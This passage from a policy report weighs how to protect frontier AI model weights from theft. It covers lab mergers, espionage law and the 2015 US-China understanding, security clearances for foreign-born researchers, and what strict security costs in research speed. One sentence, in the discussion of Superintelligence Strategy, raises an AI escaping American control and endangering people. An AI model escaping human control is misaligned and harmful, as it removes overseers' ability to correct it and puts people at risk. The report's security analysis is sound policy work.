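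The standard for "secure enough" also rises with the number of labs. For example, if the labs' risks are independent, keeping the total risk at 10 percent means limiting each lab's risk to about 5 percent with two labs, 3.5 percent with three, and 2 percent with five.

The government could give some kinds of help to five labs for little more than it would cost to help one. Once its engineers have designed a tamper-resistant chip or rewritten insecure software, every lab can use the result. Skilled people are harder to share. A red team that needs eight months for a thorough test could test a single project every eight months, but could test each of three labs only once every two years. If the government can't hire more of these people, that is a good reason to have fewer projects.

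All of this assumes that the labs are equally advanced. Scher calls that a bad assumption, but points out that people who want several labs in order to spread power rely on it. If one lab were far ahead, its weights would be the main target, and the government could concentrate on guarding that lab. But the other labs would be too weak to check its power. A balance of power between labs therefore requires the government to protect several models that are all worth stealing.

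### Stopping China and stopping weaker thieves

Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would be more useful against weaker thieves than against China. Better security would put the weights out of reach of some criminals and smaller states, but it would deter China less because China has more skill and a stronger motive. A merger might even strengthen that motive, if it made China less likely to build the most advanced AI first without stealing. Parikh found this argument hard to follow, since better security would make theft harder for China too. Hadshar and Davidson agreed that it would, but thought the extra motive might cancel the extra difficulty.

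Merging labs can reduce the risk of theft even if it doesn't affect anyone's motives. If a criminal group has a 5 percent chance of stealing from each of three independent labs, it has a 14 percent chance of stealing from at least one. Merging them into one equally secure project lowers that to 5 percent, a cut of almost two-thirds. If China has a 90 percent chance at each lab, it is almost certain to succeed against at least one of the three, and it still has a 90 percent chance against a single project. Against such a capable attacker, the quality of the defenses matters much more than the number of projects.

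Weaker thieves are worth stopping even if China can't be stopped. *implications of the ai security gap* similarly argues that a lab's security level matters even if the lab could not withstand a top state's cyber operations. But if China stole a model, weaker thieves might get it too, either by stealing it from a less careful Chinese owner or because a Chinese company published it. Transformer notes that Chinese AI companies tend to release their weights, though Beijing would have good reason to stop them from releasing a model it considered decisive.

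A merger would also offer less protection against thieves who don't need the newest model. If the project shared slightly weaker models with private companies, as in Hadshar and Davidson's limited version, a criminal group could try to steal one from the least secure company.

A mandate that brought every lab to SL4 might be enough to stop criminals and smaller states. The case for using one project to stop China would be much stronger if intelligence agencies found that China was already trying as hard as it could, or if the government had a secure site ready before the most valuable models existed. The case would be weaker if red teams found that the same attacks worked on every lab, or if the labs turned out to have very different secrets.

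## How government ownership changes the standing of espionage

Hadshar and Davidson worry that merging the labs would lead China to attack more aggressively. Government ownership could also affect how the United States can respond to an attack. American officials have long treated spying on governments as normal, since they do it themselves, but they condemn and prosecute state-backed theft from companies when it is meant to help the state's own businesses. A lab that became a state weapons program might lose the benefit of that distinction.

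### Spying on governments and stealing from companies

President Obama told business leaders on September 16, 2015, that all states gather intelligence, and that the United States would try to protect its state secrets but understood that China would keep trying to get them (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2015). He called stealing trade secrets from companies "fundamentally different" and an act of aggression.

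Prosecutors had already acted on this view. In May 2014 they charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies in the nuclear, metals and solar industries. None of the five has stood trial in the United States, but the charges put evidence of the thefts on the public record.

The distinction between commercial theft and other espionage suits the United States, which has excellent spies and many companies with secrets worth stealing. A country trying to catch up technologically has less reason to accept the distinction, and China had long resisted it.

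### The 2015 understanding

China appeared to accept the distinction on September 25, 2015, when Obama and President Xi Jinping announced an understanding in Washington. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the visit, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The two governments also agreed to hold talks twice a year and set up a hotline.

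The wording depends on the thief's method and purpose. It doesn't mention who owns the stolen property, so it would apply to frontier AI roughly as follows:

| What China does | Does the understanding forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Hacks a private lab and gives the weights to a Chinese company to sell | Yes |
| Hacks a private lab and gives the weights to its army | Probably not |
| Hacks a government project and gives the weights to its army | No |
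| Hacks a government project and gives the weights to a Chinese company to sell | Arguably yes |
| Bribes a researcher to explain a method in person | No, because the theft is not cyber-enabled |

Even the second row is open to argument. Four days after the announcement, James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, told a U.S. Senate hearing that the understanding also covered theft to help China's defense industries. The text, however, mentions only companies and commercial sectors. Clapper added that the two countries had not agreed "to stop spying on each other." He knew of no specific penalties for a violation and doubted that the understanding would work. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, described it as a confidence-building measure rather than a treaty.

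The evidence on compliance is mixed. In June 2016 the security firm FireEye reported a sharp fall in break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding, and FireEye thought Chinese military reforms and earlier American pressure had contributed. Some groups may also have become better at hiding.

By 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking its 2015 commitment. Rob Joyce of the NSA did so in November. In December prosecutors charged two men with working with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from dozens of technology companies, and officials said this violated the commitment. China denied it. Outsiders have trouble judging such disputes because the theft looks the same whether the files are meant for a company or the military.

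### Reactions to the theft of the personnel records

The distinction was tested in 2015, when the public learned that hackers had taken millions of security clearance files from the Office of Personnel Management. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, called China the leading suspect. According to PJ Media's *Director of National Intelligence* (2015), he told an intelligence conference that "you've got to kind of salute the Chinese", and that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same.

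The Hill's *Ex-CIA head* quotes Michael Hayden, a former head of both the CIA and the NSA, calling the theft "honorable espionage work" and blaming the United States for failing to protect the files. He said that, given the chance to take the Chinese equivalent, he would not have asked permission.

That same month, the vice president and the treasury secretary condemned the theft of companies' secrets, as Akin Gump's *OPM and Where The Lines Are* (2015) points out. The practical response to the loss of the personnel records was mild. In January 2017, Clapper told senators that the main action had been remediation, which C4ISRNET's *U.S. intelligence director questioned in Senate over responses to cyberattacks* (2017) describes as warning the public about the risks and improving defenses.

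A more relevant precedent for AI came up at the 2015 hearing. Senator Joe Manchin noted that China's J-31 looked much like the F-35 and asked why the United States had not retaliated for the theft of fighter designs. Work confirmed that China had stolen information from defense contractors and used it to help develop weapons. Clapper replied that the United States practiced cyber espionage too, and cited the saying about people in glass houses. Senator John McCain, the chairman, called this "astounding".

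The designs came from private companies, but Clapper still treated the theft as something that states do to each other. His answer suggests that the official reaction depends partly on what a secret is for. Officials would probably react the same way to theft from a government AI project staffed by contractors, and they might also do so if the target were a private lab building models for the Pentagon.

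### What international law says

No treaty generally forbids or permits spying in peacetime. Every state punishes foreign spies under its own law, and most employ spies of their own. Obama said that the rules for cyberspace were "not well developed" (*The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015).

Scholars disagree about whether espionage is legal in the absence of a treaty on it. Some argue that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit, and that centuries of spying show they accept the practice. Others argue that more general rules already prohibit spying. Quincy Wright wrote in 1962 that sending spies into another country violates the duty to respect its territory and independence, and Russell Buchan made a similar case about hacking in *Cyber Espionage and International Law* (2018). A. John Radsan concluded in 2007 that espionage is neither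 legal nor illegal under international law.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by a group of lawyers at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated center in Estonia, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, but that the method can make it so. Most of the group thought that a foreign agent who enters a country and plugs in an infected flash drive violates its sovereignty. They disagreed about remote theft. A few thought that stealing something as serious as nuclear launch codes would be a violation, while the majority thought the seriousness of the loss made no difference. Remotely stealing the weights of a model that could decide a war would raise the same question.

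On most of these views, it matters little whether the victim is a company or a government. International law has no settled general ban on stealing commercial secrets. David Fidler argued in 2013 that trade agreements require states to protect such secrets at home but do little about foreign spying. G20 leaders endorsed the Obama-Xi commitment in November 2015, but it was a political promise.

Government ownership could matter more for sabotage than for theft. According to the *Tallinn Manual*, a cyber operation can violate sovereignty by interfering with functions that belong to governments, such as national defense. Shutting down a military AI project would fit that description more easily than shutting down a company's chatbot. Copying a model's weights would not interfere with such a function, so this rule would give little protection against theft.

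### What a lab would lose by joining the state

If the government turned a frontier lab into a weapons program and China then stole its weights for military use, the United States could no longer present the theft as robbery of a business. It would be complaining about something its own agencies try to do to Chinese weapons programs.

Sanctions and indictments would be harder to defend under government ownership. CyberScoop's *Clapper not optimistic on China cyber deal* reports Clapper's view that conventional espionage falls outside the 2015 U.S.-China understanding and would be difficult to sanction because the United States does it too. Allies might also be reluctant to join the sanctions, since most of them spy on foreign governments.

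But the United States has not always followed Clapper's reasoning. In April 2021 it sanctioned Russian technology companies and expelled ten Russian officials, partly over the SolarWinds intrusions. In January 2025 it sanctioned a Chinese hacker over the break-in at the Treasury Department. Both campaigns targeted government agencies. A state project would weaken the argument for punishing espionage, but the government could still punish it.

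State ownership would expose insiders to harsher punishment. An American who gives defense secrets to a foreign government can go to prison for life, while one who steals trade secrets for a foreign government faces at most 15 years. The harsher penalty might deter a researcher whom a foreign intelligence officer hopes to recruit, though neither penalty deters an officer who stays in Beijing.

China would also gain a better reason to spy. States want to know what weapons their rivals are building, and they have sometimes accepted that their rivals will watch them too. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's means of verification, which included spy satellites. Watching a project's progress is different from stealing its weights, but an agent inside the project could do both, and China could describe both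 as self-defense.

### Whether a state facility would frighten spies away

A state facility might offset these losses if attackers feared a more forceful response. In CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, Jacob Wentz examines partnerships between private AI companies and the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Los Alamos, for example, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer.

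Classified weapons systems at these laboratories run on isolated networks, but much of the AI work is done on less restricted systems nearby. A thief who wanted only a company's AI secrets might therefore also collect information about nuclear work. American officials who detected the intrusion might think it was reconnaissance for an attack on the nuclear arsenal. Wentz argues that they could then retaliate for a theft they would otherwise have answered mildly or ignored. That risk might deter some foreign states from attempting the theft.

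The same possibility makes a theft that does happen more dangerous, because Washington might mistake an ordinary Chinese intelligence operation for preparation for war. Wentz also expects attackers to look for weaker targets as the laboratories become harder to enter. They might go after universities, cloud companies or other partners that share the data, and it is unclear whether the United States would retaliate as forcefully for a break-in at one of these partners.

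Wentz argues from how governments might react and cites no theft that this kind of fear prevented. The 2025 break-in at the National Nuclear Security Administration counts somewhat against the argument. The agency's nuclear role did not deter the hackers, and the United States has not publicly announced a forceful response. This is weak evidence, because the hackers may not have chosen the agency specifically and reportedly took nothing classified.

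His argument also depends more on where the AI is than on who owns it. A private model running at Los Alamos might get this protection, while a government project in a new data center far from nuclear work might not. The government could threaten to retaliate for attacks on that data center too, but it would have to persuade China that the United States would risk conflict over spying, which American agencies also do.

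### How a rival might answer a bid for superintelligence

A rival might do more than steal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, argues that a state's open pursuit of superintelligence could provoke sabotage or even attacks on its data centers.

The argument begins with the possibility that superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence. Some AI-designed weapons, such as better drones, would give a country a large advantage but leave its enemies able to strike back with nuclear weapons. Others might prevent retaliation, for example by locating every submarine or shooting down every missile. The country that had them could dictate terms to every other country. A rival that expected this outcome would have to act before the project succeeded.

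Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite a precedent for striking first from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear program. They therefore describe a single government-led project that seeks a global monopoly on power as a "destabilizing bid for dominance". A rival would also have reason to fear the project's failure, since an AI that escaped American control could endanger people everywhere.

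The United States never attacked China's nuclear program, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A state can therefore see a rival's project as a grave threat and still decide that stopping it would be too dangerous. Sabotage by hacking is less risky than bombing, so it is a more likely response to an AI project. A spy already inside the project's network could prepare the sabotage while stealing secrets.

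Much of this danger would remain if the labs stayed private. China fears the prospect of American superintelligence, and private ownership would give it little reason to relax. A government project adds clearer evidence of what the United States intends to do with the technology. Belfield's comparison of private, national and allied projects reflects this. He ranks the national project worst at avoiding both races and violent conflict, and private projects second, though he does not call them safe.

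### If China already treats private labs as state targets

One objection is that China already sees OpenAI and Anthropic as parts of American national power. According to CSIS, FBI officials have warned that China and other states are targeting American AI companies. The labs also sell to the Pentagon. If Chinese intelligence is going to attack them anyway, government ownership would give it no new motive.

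This objection is strong when applied to theft. The 2015 understanding did not reliably protect ordinary companies, and it probably would not protect the country's most valuable secrets. Losing the commercial argument would therefore probably cause few additional thefts by China's best spies. Whether China would devote more people and money to the task depends on how hard it is already trying.

The commercial argument is still useful after a theft. In October 2026, as Hess reported, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over the trade secrets that Linwei Ding took from Google, a private company. It could make a similar case against a Chinese company that sold access to stolen American weights, and sanctions can reach the foreign customers and banks that company would need. If the weights were stolen from a government project, the United States could still make part of this case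 by showing that the thief had passed them on for commercial use, but its case would be much weaker if they stayed with the Chinese army.

The objection is weaker for sabotage. China can regard a private lab as a strategic target and still hope that its owners mainly want to sell software, or that competition will keep any one of them from getting too far ahead. An announced government program to reach superintelligence first would make both hopes harder to keep. The announcement may matter more than the ownership. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission publicly urged a "Manhattan Project-like" race to artificial general intelligence while leaving the labs in private hands. A government could also take over a lab's security without declaring an aim to dominate anyone.

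## Moving AI researchers into classified work

A government that took over a lab's security, with or without taking over the lab, would have to decide which researchers could keep working there. Under current rules, it would have to exclude many of them, and some of the others might refuse to stay.

### From sponsorship to a decision

To get a security clearance, a person needs a federal agency or a cleared company to sponsor them for a job that requires one. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, finances, drug use, criminal record, travel and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers against records and may interview employers, neighbors, friends and relatives, as a former CIA and NSA official explains in Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. An adjudicator then weighs the file against 13 guidelines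 and decides whether the person is eligible. Work in a SCIF usually requires a further decision, and some agencies also require a polygraph.

People in private industry recently waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Starting the case took 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. A first Secret clearance took 197 days.

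Officials used to publish times for only the fastest 90 percent of cases, which hid the worst delays. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 days by that measure for the investigation stage for high-risk jobs, which include those needing Top Secret. If the 60-day and 97-day figures covered the same cases, the slowest tenth would average about 430 days. This is only a rough estimate, because the 97-day figure covers only industry. AI researchers with relatives abroad would probably be among the slow cases more often than most applicants.

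The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency runs most of the investigations, and its backlog grew from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the quarter that ended in June. A thousand AI researchers would add less than 1 percent to that, so the government could easily put them at the front of the line. The agency also claims that AI is cutting background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). That can't yet be true of the whole process, which still takes about eight months for a Top Secret clearance.

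### Who would be excluded

The citizenship requirement would exclude the most people. A 1995 executive order reserves clearances for US citizens. An agency with a compelling reason can give a foreign expert limited access to classified information for one project, but only to information that the United States could release to the expert's own country. Investigators must also be able to examine the last ten years of the expert's life. Contractors' employees can get such access only up to the Secret level. A British researcher might therefore get some access, but not to Top Secret work, and a Chinese citizen would get essentially none. Green card holders face the same limits and must usually wait five years before applying for citizenship.

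Naturalized citizens can hold clearances, but adjudicators ask whether relatives, property or investments abroad could expose an applicant to pressure, which depends heavily on the country. An applicant can sell an apartment in Shanghai but can do little about having parents there. Belfield notes that many government facilities go further and want employees with no close friends or family in hostile states, and in some cases want only native-born employees.

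Drug use is an easier obstacle to remove. A 2008 law forbids agencies to grant a clearance to anyone who currently uses a controlled substance unlawfully, and using marijuana legally under California law can still break federal law. Past use doesn't automatically disqualify anyone, so many researchers could qualify by stopping. Lying about drug use on the clearance questionnaire is a crime.

### How many top researchers come from abroad

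The labs don't publish their researchers' citizenship, so the best figures are indirect. The Economist examined the education of almost 4,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, in December 2025. Of those working at American institutions, about 35 percent had a first degree from China, and about as many had one from the United States. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the share from China as 27 percent in 2019, and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives it as 38 percent in 2022.

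Conference authors are an imperfect sample of frontier researchers, because the labs keep much of their best work secret. The Economist found that 15 percent of 483 people OpenAI credited for GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree. That list includes designers, marketers and managers, so the share among researchers alone may be higher. By contrast, all of the first 11 people Meta named to its superintelligence lab in 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China, as The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reported.

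Where researchers studied doesn't show their citizenship. Someone who graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing may have since become an American citizen, and an Indian who graduated from MIT may not have. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) gives more direct evidence. It found that non-citizens earn nearly half of American doctorates in AI-related fields, though some of them naturalize later. Harris and Harris write that a large fraction of researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals, but their summary gives no number.

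### An example with 1,000 researchers

Suppose the government wanted to clear 1,000 top researchers whose first degrees matched The Economist's shares. The rest of the table is guesswork. "At once" means the researcher already has a clearance or could get an interim one within weeks.

| First degree from | Researchers | US citizens | Start at once | Start after a wait | Cannot start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
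| United States | 350 | 310 | 140 | 140 | 70 |
| China | 350 | 70 | 0 | 35 | 315 |
| Elsewhere | 300 | 100 | 10 | 70 | 220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 480 | 150 | 245 | 605 |

On these guesses, three-fifths of the researchers could not join. Of those 605, 520 would fail on citizenship alone, so faster processing would not help them.

The result depends on the mix of researchers. If only 15 percent had Chinese degrees, as in the GPT-5 list, and people with American degrees made up the difference, the number excluded would fall to 465. If half of the Chinese-educated researchers were citizens, instead of a fifth, it would be about 550. Under any plausible set of figures, the project would have to do without several hundred of the 1,000.

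### Whether the others would come

Civil-service pay is an obvious obstacle. The government's general pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, while The Wall Street Journal reported that stock awards at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. But Aschenbrenner's joint venture would leave researchers on company payrolls, as Lockheed's engineers are. The government normally covers only a little over $600,000 of any one person's annual pay on contracts that reimburse a company's costs, though an agency can make exceptions for specialists it badly needs. The company can pay the rest itself, but that would be harder if the project also stopped it from selling its best models.

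Some researchers would object to the work. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to refuse to let their models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. A few dozen employees of the two companies then backed Anthropic in a court brief.

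People choose whether to sign open letters, so these numbers don't show how many researchers would refuse a clearance. The 2026 letter also objected to two specific uses of AI, and someone could sign it and still agree to guard model weights from China. A project that promised to avoid those uses might keep many of the signatories, but the government has shown little sympathy for such conditions. It called Anthropic a supply chain risk, partly because it said the company might withdraw its models over "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The same officials were trying to figure out how to adopt the company's Mythos model.

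Some lab employees already do classified work. In June 2025, Anthropic announced models for agencies that handle classified information. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon provided for cleared engineers and safety researchers to support its models on classified networks. These arrangements show that a lab can employ both cleared and uncleared people. But installing and supporting a finished model takes far fewer people than building the next one, and a lab can staff that work with employees who are eligible and willing.

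### The émigrés on the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project had much the same problem and solved it by overriding security advice. In August 1940 Army intelligence advised against employing Enrico Fermi or Leo Szilard on secret work. Its report called Fermi a Fascist and Szilard pro-German, although Fermi had left Italy after its racial laws threatened his Jewish wife, and Szilard was a Jew who had fled Berlin. The government employed both. Fermi was legally an enemy alien for most of 1942, the year he built the first nuclear reactor, and became a citizen only in 1944. Edward Teller was already an American citizen when he went to Los Alamos, but his parents and sister were in Hungary, which was at war with the United States.

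General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was willing to overrule security officers when he needed someone. In July 1943 he ordered them to clear Robert Oppenheimer, an American with many communist friends and relatives, because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential". Groves could also be strict, and had earlier tried to have Leo Szilard interned.

Two of the three Los Alamos spies discussed earlier, Hall and Greenglass, were born in New York. A rule against foreigners would have kept out only the third, Fuchs, and the project would also have lost Fermi.

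The Manhattan Project is a less helpful precedent for Chinese researchers than it looks. Most of its émigrés had fled the governments it was working against, and the war had largely cut them off from home. A Chinese researcher in San Francisco may phone her parents in China every week, and Chinese officials can visit them. She may be as loyal to the United States as Fermi was, but a foreign intelligence service could pressure her more easily.

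### Qian Xuesen and the China Initiative

Qian Xuesen, who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, held a clearance during the Second World War and interviewed captured German rocket engineers for the US government. In 1950, after he had applied for citizenship, the government withdrew his clearance, accusing him of having been a communist in the 1930s, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him and then kept him under surveillance for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. They let him go in 1955, while the United States was negotiating for the release of Americans held in China. Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary, called the expulsion "the stupidest thing this country ever did." Qian went on to lead China's missile program.

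China would probably have built missiles without him, though perhaps more slowly. The five-year delay did little good because his ability as a scientist was worth much more to China than any American secret he remembered.

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to stop economic espionage, but many of its cases accused academics of failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. MIT Technology Review found in December 2021 that only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

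The suspicion continued after the program ended. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' ties to China, according to The Economist. Officials had considered barring foreign staff at every American lab from frontier models even before the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, according to a report cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

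A researcher born in China would have to list every relative and foreign friend on a government form before joining the project. Someone with nothing to hide might still decline to join, because an honest mistake on the form could later look like a lie.

### Interim clearances, waivers and a small core

**Interim clearances** let people start work before their investigations end. The Performance Accountability Council reports that about 80 percent of federal workers going through vetting don't have to wait for a final decision, but only about half of agencies responded, and the figure covers many jobs far less sensitive than classified AI research. In January 2025 President Trump authorized interim Top Secret access, including to compartmented information, for some White House staff for up to six months. One aide reportedly worked there for more than a year without completing the normal process.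 A frontier project could enforce its time limits more strictly. But interim clearances favor applicants with simple files, so they would mostly speed up the people who were likely to get a clearance anyway. They also let people see secrets before their investigations are finished, which is a security risk for a project meant to keep spies out.

**A special track** could have its own investigators and adjudicators, and could consider foreigners individually. The president could create one quickly, because the citizenship rule comes from an executive order. In the example, 200 of the researchers with first degrees from neither country lack American citizenship. If the president waived the rule for these 200 and 80 percent passed vetting, the number excluded would fall from 605 to 445. Most of those still excluded would be Chinese-educated. Admitting Chinese citizens would be a larger political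 risk for a president, since a single spy among them would discredit the whole policy.

Citizenship itself is harder to speed up. The law allows early naturalization for extraordinary contributions to national security, but for no more than five people a year.

*AI Security Priorities* suggests that a lab could also set up its own vetting outside the federal system. The lab would hire specialists in clearance work to check finances, foreign contacts, drug use and online behavior. This could allow it to keep a loyal Chinese citizen whom federal rules would reject. But a lab can't search the government's intelligence files, which would be most useful for vetting these applicants.

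**Clearing only a core** of a few hundred people reduces the paperwork and the number of people who could betray the most valuable methods (see the section on insiders). In the example, 395 of the 1,000 people could eventually get clearances, so a team of 300 looks feasible. But the government would want the best 300 of all 1,000, and if talent were spread evenly across the groups, about 180 of those 300 would be ineligible.

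Whether a project can tolerate losing researchers who can't get clearances depends on how replaceable they are. It can probably replace an engineer who maintains training software, with some delay, but it may be unable to replace one of the few people who understand why a new training method works. Groves dealt with this problem by granting exceptions to individuals, and a core team would probably need someone with similar authority. The government could start by asking each lab, confidentially, which of its fifty most important researchers could get a clearance. The answers would be much more informative than any estimate based on conference papers.

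### Where the excluded would go

As long as several American labs stay private, a researcher who can't work on a classified project can join one of them. If the government merged all the labs into a single classified project, that researcher would have no American frontier lab to join. They could take other work in the United States or move to Canada, Europe or China.

So far, few established researchers have left. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, while ten had moved to Chinese ones. About a quarter of scientists with American doctorates eventually leave the country, according to *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025). But the 87 stayed while they could still do frontier work in the United States, so their choice is weak evidence of what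 they would do if they lost access to it.

A few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. But China would not need every researcher the United States excluded, because it already trains many of its own. More than half of the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's main papers have never worked or studied outside China, according to the Hoover Institution (2026).

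The excluded researchers would also know the lab's current methods, so a clearance system that pushed them toward a rival could cause some of the leaks it was meant to prevent. Most would presumably keep their promises of confidentiality, but an American court would have little power over one who broke them in Beijing. Their knowledge would lose value over time. If methods keep improving at their past rate, two-year-old methods will need about eight times as much computing power as the newest ones for the same result. The government could pay excluded researchers to do unclassified work for two years. That would treat them better than it treated Qian, and would cost little compared with a data center.

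Paying current researchers would not help recruit the next generation. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, though more still arrive than leave. Among NeurIPS authors with first degrees from China, the share who stayed in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 68 percent in 2025. A student in Beijing or Bangalore who expected to wait ten years or more for a green card, citizenship and a clearance would have another reason to start a career outside the United States.

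## What classified-grade security costs in research speed

The researchers who did get clearances would also work more slowly, because security rules hinder researchers as well as spies. With China close behind, a slowdown could shrink the United States' lead as much as a theft would.

### Where the time goes

RAND's report on protecting algorithmic secrets illustrates how compartmentation slows people down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a data specialist, Dr. Chen, who wants to know how another team's training recipe responds to different mixes of data. At the lowest of their five levels, she can open the other team's files. At the third, someone on that team writes her a summary that leaves out the techniques. At the fifth, she doesn't know who is on the other team. She sends her request through an administrator who isn't cleared to understand it, two researchers write the summary,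 a security officer reviews it, and someone carries it to her on removable media.

Dr. Chen may lose less by waiting for her answer than by never seeing the detail that might have led her to a better question. Few people could make the connection for her, because nobody can belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once.

An air gap cuts researchers off from outside code, papers and tools. A lab can bring in copies, but the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires them to be quarantined for automated screening and human review. RAND's fourth security level rules out AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. This would hurt a frontier lab less than most companies, since the lab could run its own model inside the secure network.

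Approvals slow down experiments, especially short ones. Code for a weight enclave, for example, can't run until staff have tested and signed it. If a team works for ten days on each experiment and then waits a day for approval, it loses about 9 percent of its speed. If the work takes only a day, the same wait halves the team's speed.

Finally, a lab that isolates its best model can't sell it over the internet. It loses the revenue that pays for the next generation of chips and the users who would have shown where the model fails. The SL5 Task Force expects sales to matter less as labs automate AI research, because a model will then be worth more as a researcher than as a product. A lab that reaches that point late would have to operate for years on less income.

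RAND describes the total burden qualitatively. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the constraints to become noticeable at the third security level and to "fundamentally reshape how organizations operate" at the fourth and fifth. Their experts disagreed about whether strict security was worth it, but most on both sides accepted that it would be expensive and that it was necessary against the strongest attackers.

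A lab could roughly estimate how much classified-grade security slows research by having two similar teams work under different security rules for three months and counting the experiments each finished. That would measure the delays fairly well, but it would miss most of the ideas that researchers never had because of the restrictions.

### The 90 percent argument

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner accepts that strict security would slow the labs, and supposes that it would slow them by 10 percent. No lab would want to slow down alone, but if every lab did, research would continue at 90 percent of full speed and the United States would keep the resulting advantage over China. He thinks this is clearly better than letting China steal everything and having no advantage.

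The 10 percent figure is illustrative, and the argument compares only two extremes, perfect security and China instantly stealing everything. A government has to choose between policies that each leave some chance of theft.

Keeping 90 percent of the speed could still mean losing the whole lead. If China is six months behind and doesn't slow down, a 10 percent slowdown shrinks the American lead every month. After five years, the US would have done four and a half years' worth of work at full speed, and the lead would be gone without any theft.

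### A break-even calculation

Suppose the United States is six months ahead and needs another 24 months of full-speed work to build a decisive system. Suppose also that a theft would erase the lead, and that strict security cuts the chance of theft from 60 percent to 10 percent.

- Without strict security, there is a 40 percent chance of keeping a six-month lead, so the expected lead is 2.4 months.
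- With strict security and a 10 percent slowdown, the work takes 26.7 months and the lead shrinks to 3.3 months. There is a 90 percent chance of keeping it, so the expected lead is 3.0 months.

Strict security is better, but only slightly. The two policies would be equally good if strict security slowed research by about 12 percent. At 20 percent, the United States would lose its whole lead even if nobody stole anything.

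These inputs are assumptions. The six-month figure matches the gap in Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to a scenario about AI automating its own research by 2027. Dean also polled security professionals at workshops and reports a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. That consensus makes a high chance of theft under ordinary security plausible, but it doesn't support the specific figure of 60 percent.

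The break-even point depends heavily on how much work remains and what a theft does:

| Full-speed work remaining | Break-even slowdown if theft erases the lead | Break-even slowdown if theft halves the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 36% | 21% |
| 12 months | 22% | 12% |
| 24 months | 12% | 6% |
| 36 months | 8% | 4% |

Strict security is easier to justify when little work remains, because the slowdown has less time to add up. The case for it is weaker if a thief gets only part of the benefit. For example, China might copy a model but have too few chips to run it as widely as its American owner does. If theft only halves the lead and 24 months of work remain, the expected lead is 4.2 months without strict security and 3.2 months with it.

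Aschenbrenner would object that theft could do more than erase the lead. He thinks China may build power plants and data centers faster than the United States, so a theft that let its models catch up might let it win. If a theft put China three months ahead, the United States could accept a slowdown of up to about 17 percent.

The calculation also assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on America's. Dean describes the Chinese lab DeepSeek as a fast follower. If Chinese labs learn partly from American products and papers, they would slow down somewhat when American labs did, and strict security would shrink the lead by less than the table implies.

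The average lead also doesn't show how likely the United States is to have enough time to make its new system safe. If it needs at least three months, strict security gives it a 90 percent chance of having enough time, compared with 40 percent without it. If it needs four months, strict security gives it no chance, because the slowdown reduces the lead to 3.3 months.

The 90 percent argument leaves out moderate security. In the original example, a set of measures that slowed research by only 3 percent would beat strict security if it brought the chance of theft below about 43 percent. Aschenbrenner thinks labs could make many easy improvements, and that only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough. But he would doubt that measures with so little effect on research speed could stop a top-priority Chinese operation, and that doubt matters more to his case than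 the 90 percent figure does.

### Starting early or cracking down late

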